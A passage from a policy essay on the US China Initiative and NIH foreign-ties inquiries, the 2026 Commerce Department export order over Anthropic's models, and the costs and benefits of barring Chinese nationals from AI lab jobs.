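Charles Lieber, a white American chemist at Harvard, was convicted in December 2021 without being accused of stealing secrets. He had joined the Thousand Talents programme and denied it when federal investigators asked him directly. Yeh, in *DOJ scraps the China Initiative*, argues that this direct question set his case apart. He was also convicted of tax offences over his Chinese income. A judge sentenced him in 2023 to the two days he had already spent in jail and six months of home confinement, and in 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen. His case shows that a false answer to a clear question gives investigators much stronger evidence than a blank on an ambiguous form.

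### The National Institutes of Health inquiries

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ran a parallel campaign in which far more people lost their jobs. In late 2018 it began emailing institutions, asking them to investigate staff who seemed to have undisclosed foreign grants or posts. About 100 institutions received such requests, according to Science's *Pall of Suspicion* (2023). NIH stresses that these were compliance reviews, not government investigations. The scientist's own employer, knowing that its largest funder was watching, gathered much of the evidence and decided what to do.

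*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) gives the results up to 12 June 2026. NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and contacted institutions about 273 of them. The percentages in the table are shares of each row.

| Who raised the concern | Cases | At least one serious violation | Scientist dismissed or resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 135 | 110 (81%) | 47 (35%) |
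| The institution | 85 | 75 (88%) | 46 (54%) |
| FBI | 53 | 51 (96%) | 29 (55%) |
| Total | 273 | 236 (86%) | 122 (45%) |

Only ten of the 273 cases ended with NIH finding no violation, and 26 were still open. These figures are the best evidence for the programme's defenders, since they suggest that most of the scientists under review had failed to disclose something. But a "serious violation" means an undisclosed grant, talent award, patent or financial interest, and NIH itself decided what counted. It had also already judged all 273 cases worth pursuing.

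Only three of the cases, including Lieber's, led to criminal convictions. But 122 scientists left their jobs, and another 57 kept their jobs but could no longer work on NIH grants. Institutions agreed to repay almost $40 million, mostly without court action. About three-quarters of the 273 scientists were Asian, which Valdez and colleagues attribute to China's recruitment efforts.

Michael Lauer, the NIH official in charge, argued that if scientists lack integrity, "we can't trust them for anything" (Defense One, *The Trump Administration Drove Him Back to China*, 2020). Asking about other grants also helps a funder avoid paying for work that someone else has already funded. According to the same article, universities used to deal with non-disclosure themselves and often treated it as minor. Some scientists therefore lost their careers over conduct their employers had tolerated a few years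 earlier.

An apparent omission can also be a disclosure filed in the wrong place. The Cleveland Clinic fired the researcher Qing Wang the day after the FBI arrested him for allegedly hiding Chinese funding. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and his lawyer told the Washington Post that Wang had reported the money, but not where NIH was looking for it.

### Why the department ended the programme

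Matthew Olsen took over the national security division in late 2021, reviewed the programme, and ended it in February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that grouping cases under the China label had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also cited concerns from scientists and universities that the grant-fraud prosecutions were frightening researchers and damaging American science. He argued that threats from several hostile countries called for a broader approach.

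Olsen said he believed that genuine national-security concerns had driven the department's actions, and he did not conclude that it had been biased. APA Justice, a volunteer group that supports Asian American researchers, disagreed with that assessment but welcomed the decision, according to Scientific American. The department was judging itself, and Olsen described the review as forward-looking, so the review is weak evidence either way about past cases.

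In future cases, his division would supervise academic prosecutions and assess intent, whether an omission mattered to a funding decision, and the link to national or economic security. It would also consider civil or administrative penalties instead of charges. Scientists who voluntarily corrected past omissions and resolved any administrative inquiry would be less likely to face prosecution. Under those tests, prosecutors would probably not have charged Chen or Hu.

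Defenders of the programme can point out that Olsen also called Chinese government espionage a grave and growing threat. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, theft by insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. If collaboration is sometimes a disguise, investigators have to examine it, and people who hide a foreign employer deserve some suspicion. That is a good reason to question researchers, but a much weaker reason to charge them with fraud when investigators find only a second job.

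Some members of Congress want the programme back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) Initiative", but it did not become law. House appropriators called for a revival again in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Kansas Professor Advances Claims Over 'China Initiative' Ouster* (January 2026) still described the programme as defunct. The Justice Department has continued to prosecute individual thefts without the programme, including Linwei Ding's theft from Google.

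### What happened to research

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 tenured and tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants. Those who considered leaving did not necessarily leave, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey.

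The study's preprint, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), therefore also tracks when scientists actually moved, using the institutions listed on more than 2.3 million papers. Most Chinese-origin scientists in the United States still intended to stay, but departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began. Two-thirds of those who left went to China.

It is hard to say how much of that rise the prosecutions caused, because the same years brought the pandemic, tighter visa rules and generous job offers from Chinese universities. The method also misses anyone who stopped publishing, including people who moved to a company. Lee co-authored a separate survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, in which more than half of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others.

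In *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang compared American life scientists who had worked with partners in China with those who had worked with partners in other countries. After the NIH inquiries began, the research output of scientists with partners in China fell relative to that of the others, especially in fields that depended heavily on NIH money. The comparison accounts for shocks that affected all international work equally, but not for those specific to China, such as its long border closure during the pandemic.

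*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, by Aghion and colleagues, examines the China Initiative's effect on researchers in China. The average quality of publications fell among those who had previously relied on American co-authors. This loss was in open research intended for publication. A supporter of the Initiative might still count it as a success, but neither study shows whether fewer secrets reached China.

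Such averages do not measure individual losses. The scientist in Defense One's report returned to China and developed a fast coronavirus test there. Chen kept his job but told student journalists that the case had taken "a big toll on me and my family", according to AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn*.

### What an employer can learn from the cases

A lab deciding whether to hire someone or what to let her access can act on a lie that broke no federal law, because it doesn't have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt as a prosecutor does. The appeals court cleared Tao because no funding decision was pending, but an employer could reasonably care that a full-time professor was setting up a second laboratory and had disguised it as a German one.

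| Scientist | What the person concealed | Reasonable response from an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | Nothing the funder required him to disclose | None |
| Hu | A part-time job, under an unclear rule | Clarify the rule and ask again |
| Tao | Plans for a second professorship, on a form that asked | A hearing, and possibly dismissal |
| Lieber | A talent programme, when asked directly | Dismissal |
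| Zheng | Copying turbine designs for his own companies | Cut off access and call the FBI |

None of the first four rows involves a theft. A lab that treats every undisclosed tie as evidence of spying would have put Hu and Zheng in the same category. It would do better to record the omission as a nondisclosure, ask why it happened, and look separately for signs that anything was taken.

Hu's case also shows how an organization's unclear disclosure rules can lead to violations. His form suggested a $10,000 threshold, but officials later testified that they would have expected him to report smaller amounts. A lab can avoid this by asking about foreign payments of any size and giving examples. If it changes the rule, it should give staff a few months to correct old answers without penalty, much as Olsen's policy did for scientists.

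The choice of whom to investigate also affects what an employer finds. Suppose one in ten people in the imaginary lab with 2,000 staff has forgotten to report a foreign tie, whatever their origin. The lab examines all 500 people from country X but only 100 of the other 1,500. It will find 50 omissions in the first group and ten in the second, so 83% of the violators it finds will come from X, even though people from X are no more likely to forget than anyone else. The security team might well take that as a reason to investigate people from X even more closely.

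It would also miss many real cases. *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 152 publicly reported incidents. A third of those with a known actor and motive involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited.

Courts eventually gave Hu and Tao a chance to challenge the evidence against them. A rejected job candidate gets no trial and may never learn what the lab believed about her, so the lab has to provide some protection. Hu's university accepted the FBI agent's slides about Hu's supposed false statements, although the agent knew little about how grants worked. The tip against Tao came from someone who had tried to extort money from him. Talking to either man early on could have raised doubts about the evidence.

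A hearing helps only if the people running it are independent. Tao is suing the University of Kansas for discrimination, and in January 2026 a judge allowed those claims to proceed. KMUW's *Kansas professor falsely accused of espionage wants university to pay for firing* (2026) reports that he filed a second lawsuit in July, alleging that the university gave his case to a panel of untenured staff, whose careers depended on the university they were supposed to check. The university had not responded to that suit by early August, so this is only his account.

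GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined how five federal agencies try to prevent discrimination when they review scientists' foreign ties. Their safeguards included a published process, more than one level of review, staff training, and data on who is reviewed. A lab could copy all of these. For a researcher like the one from Beijing, the most useful addition would be a reviewer outside the security team who can hear her explanation and overturn the decision before she loses the job.

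## Excluding people by nationality, and the cost in talent

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The agencies that pursued Anming Hu and Feng Tao at least had to examine what each man had done, but the department imposed this restriction without examining anyone. It withdrew the order 18 days later. No leading American lab is known to have come closer to working under a nationality bar.

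### The order to Anthropic

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. The Commerce Department regularly uses these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This letter was far broader, requiring a licence for transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as News Times (2026) reported.

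The letter gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models might reach such services, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But a Canadian engineer in San Francisco lost access on the same terms as a Chinese one, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying a rule about particular countries to the whole world.

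The dispute began over Fable 5, not employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and said other public models could find the same software flaws.

The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The rule was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

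According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order applied the usual export-law definition of a foreign person to staff. It would therefore have applied to the researcher from Beijing if she had joined Anthropic on an H-1B visa, but not to a Chinese colleague with a green card.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organizations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees therefore needed a licence for Fable 5 but not for the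 version with fewer safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, specifically included deemed exports. Bove (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by the next day.

### What the withdrawal left open

The government dropped these controls but still claims the power to impose them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it, according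 to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Labs therefore have no public rule for when their foreign staff might next need a licence.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. The deemed-export rule covers the "release" of technology or source code, and someone who queries a model never sees its weights or code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules, and to a bill in Congress that would give it power over remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if the bureau already had that power. The government's best reply is probably that a rival could use a model's answers for distillation, which means training its own model on a large number of them. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because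 export law does not treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

These doubts apply far more strongly to customers than to lab staff. The same essay accepts that direct access to model weights is probably a release of technology. An order limited to weights would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the June letter, and it would affect the foreign researchers with the most sensitive jobs.

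Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government has withdrawn the order, so a judge may decide there is nothing left to rule on.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which foreign nationals on their staff could access the two models. That is sensible when a licence requirement is in force. Employers also have a reason to keep such a list in case of another order, but it gives them an easy way to sort staff by nationality for other purposes.

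### Proposals for a wider bar

Before the June letter, administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of that month's executive order on AI, according to The Information's reporting as summarized by Just Security. After the letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. That account comes from The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes The Information, so the exact wording is uncertain.

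On 29 April 2026, the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employed, how many of them had access to model weights, and which roles, if any, it considered too sensitive for a Chinese national to hold (Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The senators wanted answers by 26 May.

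None of the nine companies seems to have published a reply. That isn't surprising, since a company that named roles closed to some nationalities might be admitting to unlawful discrimination, and a company that said it had no such roles would invite an attack from the senators. Staff numbers would have been easier to give and would have filled a gap in what is known.

### Bars at government laboratories

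Some American government bodies already exclude people by nationality. Since 15 April 2025, a law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear-weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The law exempts US citizens and permanent residents, according to AIP. The energy secretary can waive the ban for an individual, but must tell Congress 30 days in advance and confirm that a background review found no undisclosed military or intelligence ties, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation. The Biden administration objected to an earlier version because the laboratories already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024).

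The Energy Department's other laboratories still admit Chinese researchers in large numbers. Chinese nationals accounted for about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs at the department's national laboratories in fiscal year 2025, according to a letter from Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee described in IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026). The two senators want to end this with a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), which would prohibit all national laboratories from admitting certain foreign nationals.

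NASA went further without a new law. On 5 September 2025, it began barring Chinese nationals with valid US visas from its computer systems and meetings, according to anonymous sources cited in AIP's *The Week of Sept. 15, 2025* (2025). Chinese citizens could previously contribute to research as students or contractors, but not as staff, according to SpaceDaily's *NASA blocks Chinese citizens from working on space programs* (2025). NASA confirmed the restrictions but has not shown that they followed any particular theft.

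A private lab can't simply copy these rules. A weapons laboratory can make evidence-based exceptions to its nationality bar because it can ask the FBI and the intelligence agencies about the person it wants to exempt. A private lab has no such source, so it would have to refuse every exception or guess whom to exempt.

Dutch courts rejected a similar restriction based on nationality. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialized teaching of Iranians that could help Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. In response, the Dutch government in 2008 closed certain nuclear sites and some related university courses to Iranian citizens unless they obtained an exemption. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld earlier rulings against the measure in December 2012, because the UN resolution left governments some choice about how to comply and the state had not adequately justified singling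 out people by nationality. The ruling has no force in California or London, but it required the government to explain why a nationality rule was necessary even when the risk was nuclear proliferation.

### The case for exclusion

The best argument for a nationality bar applies even to an honest researcher who has no wish to help the Chinese state. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. She can ignore the law in California, but if her parents live in Beijing, officials can visit them at any time, and they may suffer if she refuses to cooperate. No background check at hiring can rule this out, because the pressure would come later.

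A lab has no intelligence files to check for signs of such pressure, and government help may not come soon. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

Wrongly excluding a researcher also does less lasting damage than wrongly hiring one who steals a lab's weights. The researcher can find another good job, but the lab can never get its weights back. Grassley and Banks compare such a theft to losing a finished product instead of a blueprint. When nobody can estimate the chance of a theft but the loss would clearly be permanent, it is reasonable to accept a known loss to avoid it.

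Nationality is also much easier to check than friendships or promises. A review of foreign ties depends on truthful answers, and a person under threat has the most reason to lie. Supporters can limit the exclusion to the few jobs with direct access to model weights, which would leave most Chinese researchers free to work elsewhere in the lab. This narrower proposal is much harder to dismiss than a general hiring ban.

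### Replies to it

The two main parts of this argument apply to different groups of people. The duty to cooperate comes with Chinese citizenship, but pressure comes through relatives, and a researcher's parents may still live in China after she becomes an American. A bar on Chinese nationals would not cover her, yet it would exclude a Chinese citizen whose whole family had moved to Canada. To address pressure through relatives, the bar would have to cover anyone with close family in China, including some people born in the United States. It would then amount to a review of foreign ties that gave people no chance to explain them.

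Known cases give the bar limited support. A serious point in its favour is that it would have kept out Linwei Ding, who took Google's chip designs, if it had covered permanent residents as well as visa holders. But Ding wanted money, and there is no sign that anyone had threatened his relatives. The bar would have missed Chenguang Gong, a US citizen, and Peter Williams, an Australian. More than a third of the people Nowrasteh listed as spying for China were not known to have been born there.

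Anyone who accepts the argument about permanent damage has even more reason to adopt two-person approval and limits on outbound data first, because those controls cover the insiders nobody suspects.

The remaining objection is that excluded researchers may go to work for China. The usual example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government revoked his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist ties and held him under restrictions for five years. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. One case from the 1950s can't show what would happen to AI researchers today, who have many more employers to choose from. But China is trying to attract them. According to Just Security, it recruits through a programme called Qiming and has approached top researchers with no ties to the country. There is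 some evidence on how many would go.

### Who has left, and why

Most leading Chinese researchers who were already established in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, tracked 100 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had taken their first degree in China and worked at US institutions. In 2025, 87 of them were still at US institutions, a high share given that those six years included the China Initiative, the pandemic and tighter visa rules. But these researchers already had good jobs and, in many cases, probably green cards, so the figure doesn't show whether new graduates in China still want to come.

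MacroPolo's conference samples suggest that fewer Chinese AI graduates need to go abroad. Among researchers who wrote leading papers, the share working in China rose from 11% to 28% between 2019 and 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. If established researchers mostly stayed where they were, much of this change must have come from people who built their careers in China.

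Just Security credits MacroPolo with a more comforting figure, that 72% of Chinese-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. That can't describe the 2022 sample. About 47% of those authors had studied in China, so if 72% of them worked in the US, they would make up 34% of the sample. That would leave only 13% who had studied in China and worked outside the US. But 28% of all authors worked in China, so more than half of them would have to have studied elsewhere.

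Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people named on papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, so no American hiring rule would have affected them directly. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often for only a year. Supporters of exclusion can argue from this group that America trained its competitors, and opponents can argue that it failed to keep them.

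There is no sign of a mass departure up to the end of 2025. Chinese-educated researchers made up a larger share of authors at US institutions in The Economist's count of the 2025 conference than in the 2019 sample. But the conference papers were written before the June 2026 order, so the count cannot reflect its effects.

The reasons for individual moves are harder to establish, as they were for the scientists who left after the China Initiative began. An AI researcher who leaves California for Shenzhen may be escaping suspicion, taking a better job, or both. In 2025 Shunyu Yao, a Chinese researcher at Anthropic, resigned and joined Google DeepMind. He wrote that Anthropic's hostile public statements about China made up about 40% of his reasons. Another researcher with the same name left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, and he seems to have been drawn more by the senior job.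 The first Yao left for an American competitor, so his move was not a loss to the United States.

An industry-wide bar would remove that option. To measure how much such a policy drives people away, one could compare researchers it covers with equally good colleagues it exempts, such as visa holders with recent green-card holders. If both groups left at the same rate, better offers elsewhere would be a likelier cause than the policy. The published figures don't separate people this way, so any claim about how many researchers American policy has driven out is partly a guess.

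China's own travel restrictions make the figures harder to interpret. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Fewer arrivals from China may therefore reflect Chinese policy as much as American policy. The restrictions could also help American labs keep researchers, because those who go home may not be free to leave again.

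### What one lab would lose

Nobody outside the labs can calculate how much talent they would lose by barring Chinese nationals, but an example shows what the loss depends on. A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work directly with model weights. If 35% took their first degree in China, as in the 2025 conference sample, and 60% of those are still Chinese citizens (a guess), a bar would cover 210 people, 21 of them in weight-access jobs. If only 15% had studied in China, the share with a Chinese degree among the people credited on GPT-5, it would cover 90 people, nine of them in weight-access jobs.

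Replacing these researchers would be easier in some jobs than others. Suppose the lab usually hires the best 100 of 2,000 applicants, 21% of them Chinese citizens, and ability is distributed the same way in every nationality. Without the Chinese applicants, it would hire 100 of 1,580. If ability follows a bell curve, the average recruit would be only about a tenth of a standard deviation worse, but the lab would also expect to lose two of the ten best applicants. It could accept that loss if it thinks its progress depends on solid engineering, but not if it thinks a handful of people produce most of the important ideas.

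Researchers the bar doesn't cover might also leave. If about 70% of the lab's researchers were born or educated abroad, the bar would not cover 490 of them. Some would be naturalized Chinese Americans with friends among the 210 barred researchers, and others would wonder whether their own country would be barred next. If one in ten of the 490 resigned, the lab would lose another 49 people.

The next table compares the cost of a bar with its benefit, under the earlier assumptions that one in 500 people from the excluded country is an insider, that an insider has a 10% chance of carrying out a theft, and that losing a researcher costs $1 million. The assumed cost is $200,000 for someone who only loses access to weights and keeps working on other things. The table leaves out the 49 resignations.

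| Bar on Chinese nationals | People barred | Cost | Theft damage at which the bar pays for itself | The same, if access limits cut the chance of theft to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research jobs | 210 | $210 million | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Weight-access jobs only | 21 | $4.2 million | $1 billion | $20 billion |

These thresholds compare a bar with doing nothing. They would roughly double if the alternative were a closer look that halved the risk.

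The narrow bar is much easier to defend than the broad one, and someone who expects a theft to cost tens of billions of dollars could defend it even after the lab has limited access. But that conclusion depends heavily on the $200,000 figure. If half of the 21 people resigned because they could no longer do the most interesting work, and each resignation cost the full $1 million, the cost would rise to about $12.6 million and the last threshold would rise from $20 billion to $60 billion. The narrow bar would also probably be unlawful in California without a government order.
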